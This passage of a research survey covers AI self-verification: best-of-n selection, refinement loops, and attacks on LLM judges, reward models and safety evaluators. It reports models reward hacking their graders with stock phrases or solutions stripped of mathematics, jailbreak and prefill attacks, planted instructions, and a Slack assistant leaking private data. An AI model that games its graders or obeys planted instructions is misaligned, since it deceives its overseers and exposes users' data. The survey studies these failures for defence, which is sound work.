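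On TruthfulQA, the sum beat self-verification for all five models. TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, so it usually gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. Rewording the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Models that rate their own misconceptions as correct would produce this contrast between the datasets, but Phalod warns that the datasets also differ in other ways.

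The poor result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The model answered only 27.8% of the ARC questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test also used a single token's probability as the verdict, so the model could not write out any reasoning first.

AUROC here compares answers to different questions, whereas best-of-n has to compare answers to the same question. A confidence score could achieve a high AUROC just by being higher on easy questions, yet not help choose among 16 attempts at a hard one.

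### Choosing among several answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested self-verification for this purpose with small Qwen3 models. Their main interest was in using the accepted solutions as training data, but they also applied the same checks at test time. The model drew up to eight solutions to each problem and put them through three checks:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model infers the question from the solution, then judges whether it matches the real one.
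2. **Facts and logic.** The model looks for false statements and faulty steps.
3. **Correctness.** The model judges whether the answer is right.

The model repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. On AIME 2026, a competition for strong high-school students, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.3% to 68.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 62.0% to 67.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved only from 9.7% to 10.7%.

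The baseline is a single answer, while the checking procedure can take 168 model calls per problem. Choosing at random among the eight solutions would not have raised expected accuracy, so the checks helped. But a majority vote over the same eight final answers would take only eight calls and might achieve much of the gain.

Majority voting doesn't work for programs or proofs, because two correct ones rarely match word for word. The usual alternative is to have the model score each candidate, but the scores tend to bunch at the top. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) describes a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum score of 10. The solution it selected was too slow to pass the tests. Rawal and colleagues found similar ties when a model graded images.

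Singh and colleagues argue that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, because a score given in isolation has no fixed scale. A model may score leniently on one occasion and strictly on the next. When it sees both answers together, leniency that applies equally to both cancels out. Errors that raise every candidate's score equally also cancel out, but a misconception that favours only the wrong answer does not.

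Comparing all pairs of 16 candidates would take 120 calls, so V1 runs a tournament in the style of a Swiss chess event:

1. Pair the candidates at random, then add matches until each has had at least two, choosing opponents with similar results.
2. In each match, the model sees both candidates and rates each from 1 to 10.
3. Rank the candidates by their weighted share of wins, then match neighbours in the ranking that have not yet met.
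4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, and return the top candidate.

If candidates $i$ and $j$ receive ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the match has weight $w_{ij}$, and candidate $i$'s overall score is $\mu_i$:

$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,0.1\right),\qquad \mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A 9–3 win has a weight of 0.67, six times that of a 6–5 win.

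With 16 candidates, the tournament beat individual scoring by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gain for GPT-OSS-20B on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The same model improved from 66.1% to 73.3% on the programming benchmark CodeContests. The tournament can use more calls than individual scoring, but it also did better with the same number of calls. With 64 calls in total, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 45% on programming benchmarks using the tournament, compared with 33% using individual scoring, which spent its calls on drawing and grading more candidates.

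Singh and colleagues also tested repairs to real software, using 300 reported issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue, then judged them without running any code. The first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, the patch with the highest individual score resolved 28.3%, and the tournament winner resolved 33.3%.

These are good results for self-verification, but they come from pools of 8 or 16 candidates, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands at which some reward models did worse than a single draw. A larger pool could contain a wrong answer that beats every correct one in a direct comparison.

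### Scores that rise without accuracy in refinement loops

In a verification-refinement loop, the generator uses the verifier's criticism to write its next attempt, so the verifier's blind spots can affect that attempt. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, ran such loops with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They chose mathematics problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time and ran 32 loops of up to 20 rounds on each. When the model had no special training, the verifier's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stagnated.

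Self-verification also made almost no difference on a set of hard science questions. Accuracy rose from 1.5% to 2.1% on the hardest group and fell from 11.5% to 11.4% on the rest.

In one example, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The generator gave 1010 as the whole-number part of the limit, as if all the starting terms counted equally, and the verifier accepted this. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the average longer and so count more. On another problem, the verifier rejected a wrong answer of 54, recalculated, got 54 again, and ended its critique by calling the answer correct.

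Wu and Raghunathan attribute the rising scores to the loop finding wrong solutions that look more and more plausible. But false acceptances would accumulate even if the solutions never became more persuasive. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Almost every loop will then accept an answer within 20 rounds, but only about 14% of the accepted answers will be right.

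The verifier's criticisms were more useful than its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdicts and had the untrained model write only the feedback. On the easier group of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher than when the only feedback was that the solution appeared incorrect. The model could therefore often give useful feedback on a wrong solution once it knew the solution was wrong. Training the verifier made its scores correspond more closely to accuracy.

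Stronger models have the same problem with proofs. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "cognitive well" for a loop that settles on a wrong proof that the system's own grader rates as essentially correct. They cite a test of an earlier system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 30 olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, the system produced a proof that its internal grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. The five independent gradings gave little protection because they shared a weakness, which Dang and colleagues traced to a loophole in the grader's prompt. A better prompt might therefore have prevented some of the failures.

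Wrong candidates can also mislead later attempts. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model writes several solutions in parallel and uses two of them as material for the next round. When they passed on only wrong solutions, accuracy on two years of AIME problems dropped sharply, even though they had instructed the model to treat the solutions as unverified. Accuracy fell considerably more for OpenAI's o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Madaan and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker self-verification in o3-mini, although a model that is worse at solving the problems from scratch would also depend more on the solutions it is given.

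The same study has some of the clearest evidence that self-checking helps. When the models graded their own solutions and passed on the two they rated highest instead of two chosen at random, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 5.8 points in all 12 combinations of model, year and thinking budget. Refinement also helped overall. With the same amount of sequential computation, o3-mini's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 76.9% with one long chain of reasoning to 81.5% when it repeatedly revised a single solution, and to 86.7% with the parallel method.

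### Asking a narrower question

Dang and colleagues try to get the model out of cognitive wells by having it state each doubtful step of a proof as a separate conjecture. Fresh copies of the model that have not seen the proof then try to prove both the conjecture and its negation. If one of them proves the negation, the next round of solvers receives that result as a reason to abandon the flawed approach.

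With the same model in every role, this system raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on the 30 olympiad-style problems from 23.8% for a single call to 85.7%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2% to 66.7%. The system makes many more attempts than a single call does, so the conjectures can't account for all of the gain. Still, the results show that a current model can benefit much more from checking its own work than the early studies suggested.

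Jin and colleagues tested a similar idea on medical images. In ordinary loops of five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted, while at most 5.9% ended up corrected. The researchers then had the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, the model identified the smallest visible difference that would decide between them, and a fresh copy of the model looked only for that feature. This check caught 23.9% of false acceptances and wrongly overturned 12.1% of correct acceptances. It cannot catch a mistake that the second attempt repeats, which is probably the main reason most false acceptances survived.

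## Tests with inputs made to fool the verifier

Most of the bad outputs described so far came from a generator doing its ordinary task. In an attack test, someone chooses the input because it makes the verifier err, so the verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its performance. Even an error too rare to appear in best-of-n sampling matters, because an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

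Hostile text can enter a self-verifying system through the prompt, where it can, for example, get the generator to answer a request it would normally refuse, or through a candidate answer, where it can make the verifier accept something wrong. If the same model generates and verifies, one piece of text might work on both, since whatever in the weights makes the generator comply could also make the verifier approve.

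### Language models as judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found their main example in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by accident. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge to compare each answer to a reference, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, and the judge kept marking it correct.

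They then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges on five benchmarks. Some were single punctuation marks, and others were opening phrases in one of four languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The judges also received the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of ordinary judging.

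| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

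Seven of these eight judges have ordinary accuracies within about three points of one another, yet their false-positive rates range from 0.1% to 80.6%. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28.2% of the empty responses on AIME competition problems but only 0.7% on a general question set, while o1 accepted 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for current judges.

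*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, traces this kind of failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of grading the answer. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation but shows that it is incomplete. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-domain questions.

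The review also associates larger models with greater vulnerability, but the pattern is less consistent within the Qwen2.5 family. The false-positive rate was high at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low at 7 to 14 billion and high again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, at 0.5 billion, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with human ones barely more often than chance.

To make a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers off after the first sentence, labeled the fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this data to produce Master-RM-7B, and the rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on the same 160,000 examples without the fragments, had a rate of 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a verifier.

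The fragments did not include any of the ten test responses, but they were similar in kind, so the test is weak evidence about other attacks. New phrases are also easy to find. One close in meaning to a test phrase made GPT-4o accept 16.1% of empty answers on grade-school arithmetic, so a list of banned phrases would not be enough.

Later studies used stronger attacks on retrained judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, including one by Li that searched automatically for text that fools a given judge. The search pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

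Li also retrained a judge on the text the search had found. In reinforcement learning runs against that judge, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining seems to have kept training runs from finding the flaw by chance, but it didn't protect the judges against a deliberate search.

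This difference between training and attack probably applies more widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted loopholes in a verifier for arithmetic tasks. One loophole reduced the trained model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the model never learned to exploit another that worked only half the time, which would still be useful to an attacker.

The form of the verifier may also matter. The survey also covers work by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the best-of-n proofs). In up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out a verdict, but verifiers that output only a score or label resisted them. Verifiers that run a program instead of a neural network can also be fooled. On 28.5% of a sample of software tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

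### Step-by-step reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which should make it harder for a bad solution to get a high score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three open process reward models for mathematics, two Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so their score after the last step is the total. The Qwen model checks for errors, so its total is the score of the worst step.

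Rewording a solution rarely changed its score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the score from the Qwen model by 0.78 on average, but the score from the larger Skywork model by only 0.15. Attaching a solution to an unrelated question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.32 on average and Skywork's by 0.20. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes such mismatches and Qwen largely misses them, but in their paper's averages, Qwen's score fell more.

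They then optimized a sequence of 100 tokens to raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, using full access to each reward model's internals. On eight new flawed solutions, the added text raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It had little effect on the larger one (0.32 to 0.38) and slightly lowered the Qwen model's score (0.29 to 0.25). These results come from only sixteen solutions. On the eight used for optimization, the attack also left the Qwen model's score well below its score without the added text, so the optimizer may simply have been weak.

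The Qwen model's resistance did not carry over to training. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned from its scores, the reward reached the maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem, and this scored well because a sentence without mathematics contains no wrong step. The optimized text had to raise the score of a solution that already contained an error, whereas the language model could leave the solution out.

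Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Tiwari and colleagues tested what had raised the reward by rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This removed 43% of the gain in score. They call the rest a content component, but with accuracy this low it need not reflect better reasoning. The problems came from AIME, which is very hard for a model of this size, so the model could have gained little reward by solving them correctly.

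One response is to train the reward model against an opponent. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model still accepts, and the reward model learns to catch them. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds an indexed archive of varied failures to help with auditing, and does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness. Li's results support this caution, since a new search fooled judges that had trained on the findings of the old search.

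*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers an audit meant to detect an exploitable verifier before anyone trains a model against it. Such an audit would need to cover more than one kind of pressure, because the Qwen model would have passed a test that used only optimized text.

### Self-examination as a safety check

A model can also check whether its own output is safe. *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early proposal of this kind, found that language models can identify harmful content by examining it. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* that they tested attacked inputs on more models than that paper did. They also asked what happens when the attacker targets the check itself.

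The system has a generator and an evaluator, which is a language model prompted to classify text as harmful or harmless. The evaluator receives the user's prompt, the generator's answer, or both. If it classifies the text as harmful, the user gets a refusal. The attacks add optimized text to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates with the small open model Vicuna-7B in both roles, which makes this a direct test of self-verification.

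| What the evaluator sees | Text aimed at the generator only | Strongest attack on both roles |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 95% | – |
| Prompt | 0% | 59% |
| Answer | 0% | 67% |
| Prompt and answer | 3% | 49% |

The middle column is encouraging because the text that made Vicuna comply with nearly every harmful request did not stop the same model from recognizing those requests as harmful. An attack that works on the generator doesn't necessarily fool the verifier, even when the two share weights.

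The last column gives results for attackers who know about the evaluator. Brown and colleagues emphasize that the defended system still does better than the undefended one, because text that has to work on both the generator and the evaluator works less well on the generator. But they acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible, so a determined attacker could probably exceed these rates.

With GPT-4 as the evaluator and Vicuna as the generator, the attacks on both roles succeeded at most 10% of the time. The attack text appears to be the same text that worked on Vicuna, so the test measured whether an attack on one evaluator transfers to another, not how well GPT-4 would resist text made to fool it. The low success rate is therefore weaker evidence for using a separate verifier.

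Some of the evaluators' success may also come from reacting to strange text. Vicuna flagged 91% of harmless requests as harmful when they carried a meaningless suffix that had not yet been optimized. An attack in fluent prose might therefore get past it more easily. Strange text is less likely to explain the 0% when the evaluator saw only the answer.

Commercial moderation services did much worse than the prompted models. When they checked answers and the attack text targeted only the generator, attacks succeeded 56% of the time with Azure's service, 60% with Perspective and 86% with OpenAI's. However, the scoring counted any answer without refusal words as harmful, so the services may have been right to pass some of these answers.

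### Whether a model can tell that its answer was planted

An attacker with enough access can also write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. This often gets a harmful answer to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied whether models can recognize this afterwards. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests, with and without a planted opening, and then asked each model whether it had intended its reply.

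When a planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had meant the reply in 25.3% of cases on average. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling replies with planted openings from those without. It was 74.1 percentage points less likely to say it had meant a reply when the opening was planted, but it still said so for 12.7% of those replies. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no ability to tell the difference.

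The wording of the question strongly affected the models' answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not someone had.

The models that disowned planted replies may have been recognizing harmful content rather than the planting. Their explanations mostly cited safety rules or a lack of intent. When the planted opening was harmless and unrelated to the request, the difference almost vanished for the Qwen models, though not for the Gemma ones. Nguyen and colleagues also altered six models by removing the direction in each model's internal activations most closely tied to refusing requests, and the difference shrank to within six points of zero in all six. Removing a random direction also reduced it in several models, so the refusal mechanism is probably not the only thing involved.

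Fine-tuning on the question about intent widened the difference in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The fine-tuning also made most of the models more likely to go along with a planted opening, by up to 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the same weights produce both the reply and the later judgement of it. They recommend checking outputs independently rather than relying on the model's own report.

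### More reasoning against hostile prompts

Reasoning models often check their work before answering, so longer reasoning might give them more chances to notice an attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort, without training the models on the attacks.

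More reasoning helped most on tasks with clear rules. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section containing hostile text. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. On most such tasks, the attack success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased.

More inference-time compute did not lower the attack success rate on requests for harmful information when an automated attacker could rephrase them. The attacker often found a wording that no longer clearly broke any rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules rather than to a failure of reasoning. The distinction is fair, but real safety policies are rarely as clear as the rules of arithmetic.

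Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The testers still found 20 working prompts at every level, so going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attempts they needed but did not prevent the attacks.

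Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt got o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more effective, although o1-preview was much less susceptible. At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, perhaps because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with a budget of 16,000. The prompts included an explicit rule to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning probably helped the models apply it. Extra reasoning made little difference for plainly harmful requests.

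Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. This matters little if an attacker can only affect the final answer, but more if the reasoning is visible and contains a secret, or if the model can call tools while it reasons. In a simulation of tool use, one model's resistance to planted instructions dropped from 100% to about 87%.

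Extra computation can also make a judge easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Some of these differences may come from how robust each model was to begin with. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increased the benefit. Current models may also get some of this benefit by default. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) forced a trained Qwen3-8B to keep reasoning and saw no significant improvement in how well it prioritized instructions, apparently because the model already extended its reasoning unprompted.

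These studies mostly lengthen a single chain of reasoning and don't isolate the checking within it. Wu and colleagues note that the effect of best-of-n on robustness to attacks remains largely unexplored. *ReasAlign* (2026) comes closer, with a defense in which a separately trained judge scores reasoning steps and picks the best path. Its training data include reasoning that followed planted instructions. Brown and colleagues' attacks on the generator and evaluator together would be a natural test for such a system.

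### Laboratory tests and deployed systems

Nearly all of these failures occurred in tests that researchers set up. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues ran into and the case in *Gaia2* where an agent overwhelmed its judge with complex code were not staged, but both happened during research training runs. Customers could already use GPT-4o, Claude 4 and the moderation services when researchers fooled them in benchmark tests, so those weaknesses existed in deployed products.

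None of the studies here documents an outsider fooling a verifier in a system in everyday use, though an attacker who managed it would have little reason to publish it. The closest example is a demonstrated attack on a generator rather than a verifier, which Zaremba and colleagues cite. In 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant reveal data from private channels.

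## Experiments that train a model to verify itself

Models that haven't been trained to verify their work often approve their own mistakes, and judges retrained on known attacks remain vulnerable to new ones. Training one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions might work better, because the verifier then learns from the generator's current mistakes. Most studies of this idea measure accuracy on ordinary mathematics or programming problems, and only one of the main studies below used hostile prompts.

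### The case for joint training

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that general reward models added little when used to select among the solutions of a model trained with reinforcement learning. It explains that this training changes how a model writes, so a reward model trained on other models' solutions may score the new ones inaccurately.

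Their direct evidence is a comparison of three generators on the MATH500 benchmark, all scored by the same outside reward model. The correlation between its scores and correctness was 0.45 for a standard Llama model, 0.42 for a standard Qwen model and 0.375 for the Qwen model they had trained themselves. The drop is in the expected direction but fairly small. The correlation also depends on how often the generator is right, so differences in accuracy may explain part of the drop.

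Theory also suggests that joint training should help, because it aims to reduce the error that appears in Huang and colleagues' bound. But a few badly overrated answers can remain even when the average error falls.

### The risk of rewarding a model with its own verdict

When a network is rewarded according to its own verdicts on its solutions, training can raise the reward without improving the solutions, either by making them more persuasive or by making the verdicts more lenient. Zhao and colleagues saw a generator exploit a separate judge by writing only a stock opening phrase. When the generator and judge share weights, training the generator can also change the judge.

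The studies below mostly avoid this problem by rewarding the generator according to an answer key or a set of program tests. Their results therefore apply to joint training with reliable labels and don't show what would happen on open-ended tasks where the model's own judgment is the only training signal.

Lee and Liang train a model on solutions that it accepted itself. In most settings, the trained model did better with a single answer than the original model did with several answers and repeated checks. However, the model judges the solutions before it trains on them, so it has little chance to learn what its own checks overlook. Repeating the cycle of judging and training many times would be a harder test.

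### Solving and verifying in the same training run

Fuxiang Zhang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Draw a batch that mixes mathematics problems with verification tasks. A verification task is a problem together with a solution that the model wrote recently.
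2. For each mathematics problem, have the model write eight solutions. Reward those whose final answer matches the key, and save all eight as future verification tasks.
3. For each verification task, have the model reason about the solution and end with "Yes" or "No". Reward verdicts that agree with the key.
4. Update the model on both kinds of reward, and discard saved solutions that are more than 60 steps old.

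The last step keeps the verifier from practising on clumsy solutions from early in training.

A simple reward for correct verdicts worked poorly because correct solutions soon outnumbered incorrect ones. The researchers therefore made the reward depend on the problem's difficulty. If $G_c$ of the $G$ solutions to a problem are correct and $G_i$ are incorrect, accepting a correct one earns $2G_i/G$ and rejecting an incorrect one earns $2G_c/G$. When six of eight solutions are correct, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. A verifier that accepts all eight or rejects all eight earns 3 points in total, while a perfect verifier earns 6.

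At test time, the model draws 16 solutions and takes a weighted vote. A solution with verification score $s$, the probability the model gives to "Yes", counts as $1+\alpha s$ votes for its final answer. The table compares this weighted vote with a single answer, an ordinary majority vote, and best-of-16 using the outside reward model. All figures are accuracies in percent, and all the candidates come from the jointly trained models.

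| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Best-of-16, outside verifier | Majority vote | Self-verified vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH500 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 26.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 37.7 |

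This is close to the direct test that the best-of-n experiments lacked, which keeps the candidates the same and changes only the scorer. But the outside verifier picked a single solution, while the self-verifier only adjusted a vote. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where self-verification helped in five of six rows, by 1.0 to 5.7 points.

Even these gains are hard to interpret for the smaller model, which used $\alpha=0.1$. At that setting, each solution counts for between 1 and 1.1 votes, so with 16 solutions the verifier can break ties but can't overturn a lead of even one vote. A gain of 5.7 points from ties alone would be surprising, and some of it may come from chance or other details of the vote. The verifier can also only break ties at $\alpha=0.03$, so both settings should pick the same answer from the same solutions, yet the reported MATH500 accuracy was a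 point lower at $\alpha=0.03$.

When $\alpha$ was raised to 1.0, which gives the verifier more weight, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 91.0%, no better than with an ordinary vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited ability to verify. The 7-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to $\alpha$.

The trained models' verdicts were better than the base models', but they didn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones very well. The larger model judged 87.2% of its own MATH500 solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the base model and 85.2% for GPT-4o. Since about 84% of those solutions were right, accepting every solution would have scored almost as well. The smaller model's verdicts on AIME 2024 were right 56.7% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by rejecting every solution.

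Joint training also made the models somewhat better at solving problems. The smaller model scored 43.0% on AIME 2024 after joint training, compared with 37.7% after training on solving alone, but the larger one barely changed (20.0% compared with 19.7%). *Trust, But Verify* (2025), a slightly earlier method unrelated to the survey of almost the same name, also improved both solving and verification. Its verification accuracy on hard mathematics was up to 2.8 times that of a model trained only to solve.

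These experiments measure accuracy on ordinary problems. A vote over 16 answers is also a poor test of stability, because a single overrated answer can have little effect on the result.

### Training on verification alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving problems. They then tested how well the models solved problems.

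At each step, the current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labels each solution right or wrong. The researchers drop malformed solutions and problems the model never solves. They then select 128 of the remaining solutions, half right and half wrong, from varied problems. The model judges these and earns a reward for each correct verdict. Without the even split, a model could score well by always giving the more common verdict.

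The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns give results for training that combines solving and verifying, either within every step, as Fuxiang Zhang and colleagues did, or in alternating phases.

| Model size | Solving only | Verifying only | Both in every step | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
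| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 40.3 |

On average, learning to verify improved problem solving about as much as learning to solve did. One way to judge a solution is to solve the problem again and compare answers, so a model rewarded for correct verdicts may also get a lot of practice at solving. Some individual results differed widely, however. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after verification training and 18.1% after solving training.

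The verification-trained models also used far fewer tokens. The largest averaged 1,152 per problem, compared with 4,458 for its solving-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better error detection, which reduces unnecessary rechecking. But reinforcement learning on solutions commonly makes reasoning longer, as Singh and colleagues saw, so the gap may be partly due to the solving-trained model's reasoning getting longer during training.

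Better evidence for error detection comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, which the models then had to continue. The model trained to verify recovered from these mistakes significantly more often than the base model or the model trained to solve problems.

They also claim that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it a better verifier. This holds for their smaller models, but not clearly for the largest. When the largest model judged solutions written by a different model, its verdicts were right 64.5% of the time before training, 68.8% after training to solve problems, and 69.5% after training to verify solutions. For the smallest model, the figures were 45.6%, 46.0% and 62.3%.

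Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote lowered accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 14.3% to 10.7% without training, and from 15.8% to 13.6% after training to solve problems. After training to verify, adding the verdicts left Minerva accuracy at 16.2% and raised MATH500 accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30. Verification training thus stopped the verdicts from lowering the vote's accuracy, which is a modest but real improvement. The study did not test attacks, and the vote again limits the effect of a bad verdict.

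### Two ways joint training can collapse

Singh and colleagues, whose tournament method has a model compare its own solutions in pairs, also trained a model to make these comparisons. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 24,000 programming problems. For each problem, the model writes four solutions, and test cases determine which are correct. The model then rates pairs of them, and training uses the rewards for both solving and rating to update the same weights.

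After rescaling the ratings to between 0 and 1, the reward for rating solutions A and B is

$$r=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf 1\big[|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the rating, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The bracketed condition means that a rating earns nothing unless it is within 0.2 of the truth.

Singh and colleagues added this condition to prevent what they call the safe bet collapse. Without it, the verifier learned to give every solution a middling score, since a score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 whether the solution is right or wrong. A verifier that can tell right solutions from wrong ones would earn more by giving scores closer to 0 or 1, but early in training it may not be able to, and it can get stuck giving middling scores. With the condition, a score of 0.5 earns nothing. Singh and colleagues found that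 removing the condition ruined the model's problem solving as well as its verification.

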